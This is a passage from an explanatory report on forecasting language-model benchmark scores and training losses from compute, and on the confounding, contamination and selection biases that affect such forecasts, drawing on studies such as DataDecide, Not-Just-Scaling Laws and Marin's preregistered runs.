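A forecaster can use the formula to convert a forecast into an expected score on any benchmark in the index. A forecaster can also convert it into the time horizon measured by METR, a research organization, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes about half the time. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of this horizon. If that relationship still held, 14 points a year would mean about a sevenfold annual increase. It may not have held, since Epoch AI described it only for the models available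 at the launch.

The same data can be combined with compute. The compute estimates below assume 2 trillion training tokens for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3:

| Model | Release | Estimated compute (FLOPs) | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10²² | 98.4 | 89.3–105.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 113.6 | 106.0–117.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 116.3 | 108.7–119.3 |
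| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 122.6 | 117.3–125.6 |

Within the Llama 2 family, ten times the compute added 15 points. Llama 3 8B came out nine months after Llama 2 70B, used slightly less compute and scored almost 3 points higher. The intervals overlap widely, so this one comparison is weak evidence of a real difference. If the gap is real, someone measuring algorithmic progress would count it as Meta getting more capability from the same compute.

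### Training on material that resembles the test

Such a gap may also arise because newer models have often been trained on more material that resembles the test. This differs from contamination, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data. A developer can raise a model's GSM8K score by adding thousands of school mathematics problems to the training mixture, without ever seeing the GSM8K questions.

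In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt don't consider training on the test task cheating, but they show that it distorts comparisons between models that did different amounts of it. It also distorts estimates of how much compute improves scores, because newer models tend to have had both more compute and more of this training.

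Suppose that ten times the compute adds 10 points to a score, and that better training practice adds 3 points a year. If compute grows tenfold every two years, scores rise by 16 points over that time. A fit that uses only compute would attribute all 16 points to compute. It would then predict a 16-point gain for a team that scaled up an old recipe tenfold, when the actual gain would be 10 points.

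As a correction, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same task-related data before testing it. On MMLU and GSM8K, newer models had outscored older ones with the same compute, but this advantage largely disappeared after the correction. Abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly at large scale also improved more gradually. In a 2025 follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Hardt and other colleagues found that model rankings are more consistent across benchmarks after such training.

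The correction requires access to the weights, or at least to a fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't apply it to many closed models. Corrected scores measure how well a model could perform after fine-tuning rather than how well it performs as released. This makes them more useful for estimating the effect of compute but less useful for predicting what users will get.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues offer a partial reply. Their boundaries describe the best of many fine-tuned versions, among which practice is probably common. Four of the six boundaries hardly moved from one period to the next, which suggests that more practice wasn't steadily raising top scores on those four benchmarks. On the older version of the leaderboard, however, top scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA jumped between the first two periods. By the third period, top scores had stopped improving on all the benchmarks, and only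 MMLU scores still clearly benefited from compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues conclude that these tests were either too old or severely contaminated.

They also looked for contamination in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. Models released earlier can't have trained on its questions. MATH-500, an older set of problems, was public before any of the models came out. They fitted:

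logit(AIME score) = α + β · logit(MATH-500 score) + γ · (1 if released after AIME, otherwise 0)

If later models had memorized AIME answers, they would do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict, and γ would be positive. Among 90 models with comparable MATH-500 scores, the estimate of γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This is not clear evidence of contamination, but it does not rule out modest contamination.

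The check also can't detect general training on competition mathematics, because that would raise both scores. It therefore doesn't show why the MATH Level 5 boundary kept rising. Better reasoning, more of this training and leaked questions would all produce a similar curve.

### Missing and estimated compute

Every fit of scores to compute assumes that the compute figures are correct. For open models, Ruan and colleagues calculated compute from the published numbers of parameters and tokens. Most developers of closed models publish neither. According to a reply in the comments on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. A fit may therefore lack the models closest to the one a forecaster wants to predict.

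The usual estimate of six FLOPs per parameter per token can also be wrong even when a model's parameter and token counts are public. It omits the part of attention compute that grows with context length, which Li and colleagues warn can matter for models with very long contexts. Of the 51 scaling papers in their survey, 15 don't explain how they counted compute or parameters, so anyone who combines figures from several papers may be mixing definitions.

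The estimate also leaves out the compute that other models use to generate training text, which is probably why Microsoft's Phi models looked unusually efficient in the data of Ruan and colleagues. Zhang, Jin and colleagues counted only the base model's pretraining compute in their boundaries. If developers do more post-training over time, scores at a given pretraining compute will rise, which will look like an improvement in methods.

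Random errors make compute look less important than it is. For a straight-line fit, the expected slope is:

fitted slope = true slope × v / (v + e)

Here v is the variance of the true logarithm of compute across the models, and e is the variance of the errors in it. Suppose the true gain is 10 points for ten times the compute, and the compute estimates are typically off by a factor of two, which is 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If the standard deviation of the models' compute is a factor of ten, the fitted gain is 9.2 points. If it is only a factor of 2.5, the fitted gain is 6.4 points. A pool that covers a wide range of compute is therefore much less sensitive to errors in the estimates.

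Collecting more scores reduces this bias only if the new models widen the range of compute. An error in the compute estimate for Llama 3 8B shifts all 633 of its fine-tuned versions together along the compute axis, so it doesn't average out. If every estimate in a dataset is too high by the same factor, the curve shifts but its slope stays correct. This shift doesn't harm the forecast as long as the forecaster calculates the planned run's compute in the same way.

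## Pooled correlations and controlled experiments on design choices

A team planning a training run often wants to know what would happen if it changed one setting and kept everything else the same. Comparing released models can't show this directly, because they differ in many ways at once. Statisticians call this problem confounding, and it affects any pool in which one choice tends to accompany another.

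### A newer optimizer and cleaner data

Suppose that a newer optimizer lowers the loss by 0.01 and cleaner data lowers it by 0.08. Better-funded teams tend to use both. A hypothetical pool of 100 runs of the same size might then look like this:

| | Cleaner data | Ordinary data | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer optimizer | 45 runs, loss 2.51 | 5 runs, loss 2.59 | 2.518 |
| Older optimizer | 5 runs, loss 2.52 | 45 runs, loss 2.60 | 2.592 |

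A forecaster who compares the two averages credits the newer optimizer with an improvement of 0.074, more than seven times its real effect. Comparing only runs with the same kind of data gives the right answer, but most public logs don't record data quality.

The comparison also depends heavily on the ten runs that break the pattern. If losses within a cell have a standard deviation of 0.03, the estimated effect of the optimizer has a standard error of 0.010, as large as the effect. With 25 runs in each cell, the standard error would be 0.006. If every well-funded team used both the newer optimizer and cleaner data, and no other team used either, no number of runs would separate the two effects.

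### A regression on 92 released models

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, tried to estimate the effects of design choices from 92 existing open models, released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They left out fine-tuned versions, so their sample doesn't contain hundreds of variants of one base model.

Liu and colleagues recorded features of each model's architecture and the shares of its training text that came from the web, code, books, reference works and academic sources. Many developers don't publish these shares, so they also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt, and used a language model to sort the texts by type. Where the real share of web text was known, it correlated at 0.92 with the share in the generated texts.

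They then trained XGBoost, the method based on decision trees, to predict scores on 12 benchmarks. One version used only the number of parameters and training tokens. The other added whichever features reduced the error most. They tested both versions with three-fold cross-validation, predicting each third of the models from the other two thirds. The table gives average errors in percentage points for four of the benchmarks:

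| Benchmark | Always predicting the median | Parameters and tokens | With design choices | Reduction from adding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.29 | 17% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |

The relative reduction ranged from 3% to 28% across the benchmarks. On GSM8K, scale alone removed 9.6 points of error, and the design choices removed one more point.

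Liu and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻²², but these come from repeating the procedure with 50 seeds on the same 92 models. The gain therefore doesn't depend on one particular split, but it might not appear in another set of models. If models from the same family were in different folds, a feature such as the share of code could also improve predictions by identifying the family, regardless of its own effect on the score.

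Liu and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to make code 15–25% of the training data. This is a compromise, because models with more than 20–25% code tended to score higher on HumanEval and lower on language tasks. The range comes from SHAP values, which split each prediction into contributions from each feature. These values describe how the fitted predictor uses the share of code, and it would use it the same way if code were only correlated with another design choice that affected the scores.

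The paper's abstract refers to the "negative impact" of web data on truthfulness in version 2 and to a "negative association" in version 3. A regression on released models can establish only an association.

Their estimates for architecture have the same weakness. After adjustment for parameters and tokens, accuracy was about 0.015 higher for models with rotary position embeddings, a common way to represent the order of tokens, than for other models. But the calculation doesn't adjust for data quality or release date. If newer models tend to have both rotary embeddings and cleaner data, the estimate for the embeddings includes the effect of the data, as with the optimizer in the example.

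### Twenty-five corpora under one procedure

A controlled experiment removes the correlations between design choices because one team assigns them. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this for training data in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. Every completed run used 100 tokens per parameter. The suite has more than 30,000 checkpoints, some of which supplied the training data for NeuNeu.

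Some of the corpora are well-known collections, and others are altered versions of them, such as Dolma without its code or DCLM with a stricter quality filter. Models of the same size share their other settings, so if models trained on two corpora differ by more than the variation between seeds, the difference must come from the data.

Magnusson and colleagues used the suite to test the common practice of trying several corpora on small models and training the large model on the one that scores best. They compared all 300 pairs of corpora by average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. In about 80% of pairs, the corpus that scored higher with 150-million-parameter models also scored higher with 1-billion-parameter models, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Each small run takes about 2% of the compute of a large one.

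Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small sizes and extrapolating to the large one. For the same compute, none led to better decisions than ranking the corpora at one small size. This is a little surprising, because they often saw one corpus overtake another at a larger size, and a ranking at one size gets those pairs wrong. A scaling law can predict such a crossing, but it needs runs at several sizes and adds errors of its own.

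The 80% figure doesn't measure how much the mistakes matter, because a wrong choice between two nearly equal corpora counts the same as one between a good corpus and a bad one. For some corpora, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most benchmarks, so some of the wrong choices probably made little difference.

The result also depends on the benchmark. Small models could predict the better corpus for ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter runs themselves did better than a trivial forecast.

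Scoring the small models by the probability they gave to correct answers, instead of by their accuracy, improved predictions of the better corpus on several benchmarks. With 0.01% of the target compute, these predictions were right more than 80% of the time on MMLU, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks, but they remained close to chance on two mathematics benchmarks.

### Forecasting scores from small runs

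Two attempts to predict the scores themselves came before DataDecide. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues built a testbed of 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three corpora. To find good settings, they first trained 435 small models and kept four configurations from among the best. Their trends therefore describe runs that are better tuned than those in a typical pool.

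They predicted the loss from compute and the ratio of tokens to parameters, then converted it into a benchmark error rate:

error rate = ε − k · e^(−γL)

L is the loss on C4, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. As the loss falls, the exponential term grows and the error rate drops. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the RedPajama corpus, the forecast average error rate on 17 benchmarks was within 0.05% of the true value, in relative terms. The fit used a twentieth of that model's compute.

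The forecast for HellaSwag alone was off by 26%, and by about 80% for models trained on the other two corpora. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. The error in the average forecast also depended on which runs Gadre and colleagues included. It rose from 0.05% to 10.64% when they dropped the largest model from the second step of the fit.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to forecast individual benchmarks. Their "ladder" consisted of 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which together took 1% of the compute of the two target models. They first predicted the loss on the correct answers to each benchmark's questions, then converted it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The table shows four of the eight benchmarks:

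| Benchmark | 7B, predicted | 7B, actual | 13B, predicted | 13B, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |

The forecasts were within about 2 points of the actual scores on four benchmarks, but the average error on the other four was 6.9 points. Bhagia and colleagues had excluded two benchmarks on which the small models didn't improve steadily with scale.

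For a design decision, the difference between two models' scores matters more than either score, and the ladder predicted differences better than it predicted scores. On ARC-Challenge, both forecasts were more than 10 points too low, but the predicted gain from the larger model was 1.2 points and the actual gain was 1.9. Across all eight benchmarks, the predicted gains were off by 0.8 points on average, while a forecast of no gain would have been off by 1.8. The two target models used the same data mixture, so the errors might not cancel as well between models trained on different corpora.

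*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 benchmarks that Gadre and colleagues had recorded. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse over part or all of the range. A good forecast of an average across benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a forecast of any one benchmark will work.

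Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between training corpora. Among models with the same loss on C4 text, those trained on RedPajama scored higher on CoQA, a question-answering test, than those trained on C4, but among models with the same loss on programming code, the C4 models scored higher. A model trained on web text such as C4 can be poor at predicting code and still answer questions well.

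Even controlled suites can show different trends on the same benchmark, because results can depend on details that each experiment held fixed. Ten benchmarks appear in both the 104-model testbed and DataDecide, and Lourie and colleagues highlight three whose trends differ. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the testbed but followed a clean trend in DataDecide, possibly in part because the testbed used fewer answer choices per question. BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

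### Telling a forecaster what changed

When nobody has tested a design change, a forecaster can ask a language model to predict its effect. Zhao and colleagues tested this approach on their own sweep of 72 runs, which also provided one of the seed-noise estimates discussed earlier. The sweep covered three learning rates, two lengths for the final learning-rate decay, and two versions of the code, with six seeds for each combination. One version of the code stopped updating the embedding table at step 150 of 500. The forecasters received only the first 100 steps of each run, before this change took effect.

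This gave 36 pairs of runs that differed only in the code change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both picked the better run in all 36 pairs when given a description of the change. When given the settings but no description, they were right 43% and 44% of the time, respectively. Choosing the run that was ahead at step 100 was right 46% of the time.

A forecaster that assumed any described change makes a run worse would also have scored 36 out of 36. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained another 72 runs in which some of the described changes helped. In 18 pairs, one run froze the embeddings. In the other 18, both runs froze them early and one later released them. GPT-5.6 Sol picked the better run in all 36 pairs and Claude Opus 5 in 35. Assuming that every change hurts would have been right in only 18, so the models evidently used the content of the description.

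These effects were large and came from a single mechanism. Freezing the embeddings in the first sweep raised the final loss by 0.116 on average, about 19 times the standard deviation between seeds. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted an increase of 0.098 from the description. But it also predicted that a longer decay phase would raise the loss by 0.09, and the loss fell by 0.011. A model's general knowledge is a poor substitute for testing effects this small.

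A few controlled runs were more useful. Zhao and colleagues fitted a simple rule to 12 pilot runs that included the code change, then used it to choose one run from each group of 12. On average, the runs chosen by the rule finished with a loss 0.004 above the best, compared with 0.027 for the runs GPT-5.6 Sol chose using the description and 0.060 for the early leaders.

### Reference runs as a link between projects

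Separate projects can make their results easier to compare by each training the same reference model. Suppose project A tests one optimizer and gets an average benchmark score of 0.56, and project B tests another and gets 0.54. If the reference model scores 0.55 in A's setup and 0.51 in B's, then B's optimizer added 0.03 and A's added only 0.01, even though A's raw score is higher.

For *open-sci-ref 0.01*, Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained models with 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters on eight public corpora, for up to 1 trillion tokens, and published the logs, code and intermediate checkpoints. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a project that helped with the release, describes the runs as baselines for any new method tried on one of the same corpora. The learning rate stays constant for most of each run, so outsiders can turn an intermediate checkpoint into a finished shorter run by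 adding their own decay phase, which avoids the bias of using an unfinished run.

Subtracting a reference score works only if a project's other choices add about the same amount to every model it trains. Nezhurina and colleagues provide a way to check this, because they compared their models with 1.7-billion-parameter models that Hugging Face had trained on two of the same corpora. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

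| Project | Trained on C4 | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Gain from FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 350 billion tokens | 0.506 | 0.541 | 0.035 |
| open-sci-ref, 300 billion tokens | 0.548 | 0.549 | 0.001 |

In the Hugging Face runs, FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, is clearly a better corpus than C4. In the open-sci-ref runs, the two are tied. Someone who had only the Hugging Face model trained on FineWeb-Edu and the open-sci-ref model trained on C4 would conclude that C4 was slightly better.

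A third of the disagreement between the two gains comes from a single benchmark, COPA, so noise may explain part of it. But if the rest is real, the benefit of cleaner data depends on how well the training procedure suits each corpus, and one reference run can't correct for that. Detecting this dependence would take at least two reference runs on different corpora.

Comparisons with reference runs can also be confounded. EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual model trained on 4 trillion tokens, scored lower on English benchmarks than an open-sci-ref model of the same size trained on 300 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Nezhurina and colleagues take this as evidence that mixing languages can lower performance, but they also suggest that EuroLLM's training procedure was suboptimal. The comparison can't separate these explanations. Training a model with the reference recipe on a multilingual mixture would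 test the effect of mixing languages.

They give a similar warning about trends across model sizes. If a project's small models are badly tuned, performance rises steeply with size, and the recipe appears to scale unusually well. OpenEuroLLM expects that valid comparisons over a wide range of sizes will require full scaling laws.

### Testing pooled findings with new runs

The share of code in the training data is one of the few design choices studied with both pooled correlations and controlled experiments. After their regression, Liu and colleagues trained several 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures of the Dolma corpus. About 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and 15–25% was best for balancing language and programming, in line with the pooled estimate.

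The result for web data was less clear. TruthfulQA accuracy fell as the share of web text rose, as the regression had predicted. But on a loss-based version of the test, the model trained on 50% web text did slightly better than the one trained on 30%.

Liu and colleagues also stopped these runs after 10 billion of a planned 100 billion tokens, when a cosine schedule would still have the learning rate at about 98% of its peak. The best mixture could change as the learning rate decays or in a larger model. Still, the agreement makes 15–25% code a reasonable starting point for a team's own tests.

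For many other settings, there are no controlled experiments to compare with the pooled correlations. The database of 1,726 runs that Zhao and colleagues built for retrieval has no controlled sweeps of the schedule's shape, weight decay, the data mixture or any reinforcement-learning setting. The Marin optimizer runs do vary weight decay, but only for models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues tested only their findings about data, so their estimates for architecture rest on the regression alone.

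Results from related sweeps don't always predict the result of a new one. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol which value in a sweep gave the lowest loss. It answered 61% of 70 questions correctly with related sweeps in the prompt and 46% without them, compared with 39% for a random choice. With the related sweeps, it answered all 15 questions about depth and model size correctly, where the larger model usually has the lower loss, but only 51% of the 45 questions about learning rate.

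The controlled experiments also cover only smaller models. DataDecide stops at 1 billion parameters and the 104-model testbed at 6.9 billion, while the regression includes models with up to 110 billion. Above 6.9 billion parameters, these studies offer only pooled evidence about which training data works best.

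## Which runs are never published and how that biases a forecast

A pool contains only the runs that a project published and a collector kept. If those runs differ systematically from the ones a forecaster wants to predict, selection bias skews the forecast. Adding more runs chosen in the same way doesn't reduce the bias.

### Where runs disappear

| Stage | What goes missing | Likely effect on a forecast |
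|---|---|---|
| Inside a project | Pilot runs and abandoned runs | Failures look too rare, but the effect on the trend with scale is unknown |
| In a paper | All but the best runs | Losses look too low, especially at the scale with the strictest selection |
| In a collection | Diverged runs and sparse logs | Failures look too rare and forecasting looks too easy |
| At frontier companies | Almost all logs and settings | Forecasts from open runs probably underestimate what these companies get from their compute |

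Even very open teams leave out some runs. For *Pre-training under infinite compute*, researchers released the logs of about 2,000 runs, but they first built their intuition on many much smaller runs that they left out. They tested the surviving ideas with new runs, so luck in the smaller runs doesn't inflate the published results. But a forecaster can't learn from these logs how often a promising idea fails.

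The bias also depends on why a run stopped. Leaving out a run that stopped because a machine broke down does little harm, since the breakdown probably had nothing to do with the run's loss. But if researchers gave up on a run because its loss looked bad, leaving it out makes the remaining runs better than average. Many logs don't record why a run stopped.

Collectors then leave out some of the published runs. Zhang and colleagues exclude diverged runs, which lowers the average loss. Sparsely logged community runs are harder to forecast, so a test that excludes them understates the typical error. Excluding them could raise or lower the average loss, because a sparse log doesn't necessarily mean a worse model.

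### The best of ten runs

Here is an invented example. Small runs have a true mean loss of 3.00 and large runs have a true mean loss of 2.70, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. Scaling up therefore lowers the loss by 0.30. A project publishes every small run but only the best of every ten large ones. If the losses follow a normal distribution, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean:

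2.70 − 1.54 × 0.05 = 2.62

The apparent gain is 3.00 − 2.62, or about 0.38, which is a quarter too large. The bias depends on how many large runs the project did for each one it published:

| Large runs per published run | Average published loss | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2.64 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 2.62 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 2.57 | 0.43 |

The error grows when a forecaster extrapolates. Suppose the large runs used ten times the compute of the small ones, and another tenfold increase would lower the mean loss by another 0.30. The true mean at that scale would be 2.40, but a straight line through the published averages gives 2.25.

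Selection at the small scale has the opposite effect. A team can often tune a small model many times but train the large one only once. If it publishes the best of ten small runs and its single large run, the average small loss is 2.92 and the apparent gain is just 0.22. If it publishes the best of ten at both scales, both losses are 0.08 too low but the gain is correct. A forecaster who doesn't know how many runs each published result was chosen from can't tell whether the trend is too steep or too shallow.

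The forecast also depends on why the ten runs differ. If they differ only in their seed, the best one was lucky, and someone who repeats its recipe should expect a loss of 2.70. If they differ in learning rate, much of the advantage may be real, and copying the best rate could give a loss close to 2.62. A loss near 2.62 is also a fair forecast for a team that plans to make ten runs of its own and keep the best. Luck may account for little of the best run's advantage. In the controlled sweep by Zhao and colleagues, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.006, so picking the best of ten seeds would lower the loss by only about 0.009.

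### Forecasts that assume the run succeeds

A predictor trained on a pool without diverged runs estimates the loss of a run given that it succeeds. A team planning a run also needs the probability of success. Suppose, again as an invented example, that a project launched 200 similar runs and 30 diverged. The other 170 had a mean loss of 2.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The chance that the next run finishes with a loss of 2.75 or lower is:

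P(success) × P(loss ≤ 2.75, given success) = 0.85 × 0.84 = 0.71

Someone with only the finished runs would estimate this chance at 84%. Averaging the diverged runs into the loss wouldn't help, because if they end with a loss of 7, the overall mean is 3.35, a loss that almost no run would have.

A forecaster can estimate how the settings affect the risk of failure by fitting a second model, such as a logistic regression, to all launched runs, with success or failure as the outcome. This can change which settings look best. For example, a low learning rate might give a loss of 2.72 and fail 2% of the time, while a high one gives 2.70 and fails 30% of the time. In a pool of finished runs, the high rate looks better. But if failing runs use half their budget on average before they stop, the high rate takes about 20% more compute per finished run than the low one.

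The second model needs a record of every launch, including the successful ones. In the failure test by Zhao and colleagues, a third of the runs fail by design. A forecaster can use such data to learn which settings or early signs accompany failure, then take the overall failure rate from a project that logged every launch.

Even a complete record of large training runs leaves their failure rate uncertain, because there are so few of them. If a team has completed 20 large runs without a failure, and the outcomes are independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

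Some runs succeed only because people intervene. Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model describes unstable loss at around 70,000 to 80,000 steps. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) names QK norm, which rescales some of the values used in attention, as the most notable repair. According to *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025), the model returned to its expected trajectory within about 10 billion tokens. The team then found leaked mathematics data and a problem with how it shuffled the data during the final learning-rate decay, fixed both, and repeated that phase.

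In a pool with one row per released model, a run that finished only after a repair would count as an ordinary success. A more useful record would separate runs that finished as planned, runs that finished after a repair, and runs that the team abandoned. A forecaster planning a run with nobody available to repair it could then treat only the first group as successes.

### Details that scaling-law papers leave out

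Published papers often omit details that a forecaster would need to check their results. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting*, 45 quantified a scaling law. But 11 of the 51 didn't describe the training setup, 22 the evaluation, and 23 the curve fitting. Most reported no meaningful test of their scaling law. Since most also didn't provide scores or checkpoints, outsiders usually can't repeat the fit with different choices.

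Before fitting, some researchers also dropped their smallest models, early checkpoints, or runs that did badly because the model had too many parameters or repeated its data too often. There can be good reasons for this, but a reader needs the dropped points to see how much removing them changed the result.

Li and colleagues then tested how much such choices matter. They fitted scaling laws to their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, to the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and to Porian and colleagues' runs. They compared the best model size and amount of data that each fit predicted for a given amount of compute.

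The estimated optimal number of tokens per parameter depended heavily on which runs were included in the fit. For budgets above 10²² FLOPs, the estimate was below 18 when the fit used only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when it used only runs with at least 22. Both ranges were chosen to exclude 20, the usual rule of thumb. So if every project in a pool follows a similar rule, the fit may appear to confirm the rule because nobody has published the runs that could contradict it. Removing the largest models also changed the estimate a lot.

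Using the same learning rate for every model size also gave a very different law from tuning it for each size. But including the runs at all learning rates gave almost the same law as keeping only the best runs. Badly tuned runs therefore needn't spoil a fit, at least when a project tests a similar range of learning rates at every size. This may reassure projects that are reluctant to publish such runs.

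The fitted constants could also depend on where the fitting algorithm started. On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, a search that started from the constants Hoffmann and colleagues had published ended at almost the same constants, although a wider search found a closer fit. An analyst who starts from an accepted result can therefore appear to reproduce it.

Adding intermediate checkpoints only sometimes made the laws more stable, whereas Choshen and colleagues found a consistent benefit. The choice of error measure made less difference, though the recommended amounts of data still varied widely.

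### From open runs to frontier models

Frontier companies rarely publish training logs, so forecasters often start by asking how far open models lag closed ones. Several groups have measured this gap, but most compare finished models rather than training records.

Sebastian Raschka, a language-model research engineer, compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones on a fixed version of a benchmark index. For each open model, he found how much earlier a public closed model had reached the same score, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary of his analysis from December 2026. Mozilla compared the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on benchmarks with public and private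 questions. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, gives the lag for Snowball, a Marin model with 67 billion parameters and a public training record.

| Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, fixed index (Raschka) | 2–6 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, task length (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
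| Open-weight and closed models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Snowball and open-weight models of similar size | 9–15 months |

Raschka estimates the gap on the day an open model's weights came out, and it grows until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in his analysis, was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. The larger gap on private benchmarks fits Epoch AI's concern that developers tune open-weight models to public benchmarks.

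Snowball's lag is the most relevant to a pool of training runs, because open-weight releases usually provide a finished model without a full record of its training. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Adding Snowball's lag to Raschka's gives a gap of 11 to 21 months between a publicly documented model and the closed frontier. The actual gap is probably longer, because Feuer compared Snowball only with open-weight models of similar size.

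The difference in scale is also much larger than the tenfold difference in Zhang and colleagues' test. Their largest model would have taken only 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs even if it had used the most training tokens of any run in the pool. Marin's newest model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters, its pretraining took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 1,800 times as much as Zhang and colleagues' largest model. Marin's model is also a mixture-of-experts model, and the pool has none.

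Better training recipes add to the forecast error. According to Feuer, Snowball's base model used a tenth of the compute of Marin's older 32-billion-parameter model and beat it on the benchmarks used for the older model's launch. Hall reports that another Marin mixture-of-experts model was theoretically 6.7 times as efficient as the earlier Delphi recipe, though the actual speedup on Marin's hardware was 3.6 times. A forecaster who used the older runs to predict the newer ones from compute alone would have been much too pessimistic.

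The same is probably true of forecasts for frontier companies. These companies can use any public recipe and may have better private ones, so open runs probably make their losses look too high at a given amount of compute. But a trend fitted to the models they release has a different bias. Like the leaderboard models, these are a selected group, because companies can withhold disappointing runs, so the next run a company starts may turn out worse than the trend.

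Companies occasionally disclose losses. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the log-perplexity (average loss per token) of the company's models. On an internal evaluation set, it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has now fallen below 0.8. These numbers help track OpenAI's progress, but a forecaster can't pool them with other runs because the evaluation text is private. Fitting a Chinchilla formula would also require the models' parameter and token counts.

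The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also points out that the held-out text is a small sample, and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. If the comparison is roughly right, pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning models. A perfect forecast of pretraining loss would have missed most of that progress.

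### Publishing every run

The most direct remedy is to publish every run. A project would need to start logging with its first pilots, keep the failed runs, and record why each run stopped. Marin comes close for its largest model. Hall cites public records of the architecture, data and predicted loss, and a dashboard that anyone could follow during training.

Publishing the number of attempts would also help. In the best-of-ten example, a forecaster who knows that there were ten runs and that their standard deviation is 0.05 can add 1.54 × 0.05 to the published loss of 2.62 and recover the mean of 2.70. This works only if the ten runs are like independent draws from one distribution, so it wouldn't work well for a sweep in which a few learning rates were obviously too high.

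Even if every run were published, the data would lack runs that nobody launched. If every project trains on about 20 tokens per parameter, for example, complete logs will still contain little evidence about other ratios. Full publication would also help companies' competitors. OpenAI acknowledges that even its few loss values give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, and complete logs would reveal much more.

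### Registering predictions before training

A team can also publish its forecast before it knows the result, so it can't choose the formula, runs or metric afterward. Li and colleagues showed how much these choices can matter.

Marin has done this for several large runs, including the largest Delphi model. For a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, the team predicted a loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The final loss was slightly lower. Hall puts it within 1% of the prediction, so it was between about 2.23 and 2.25.

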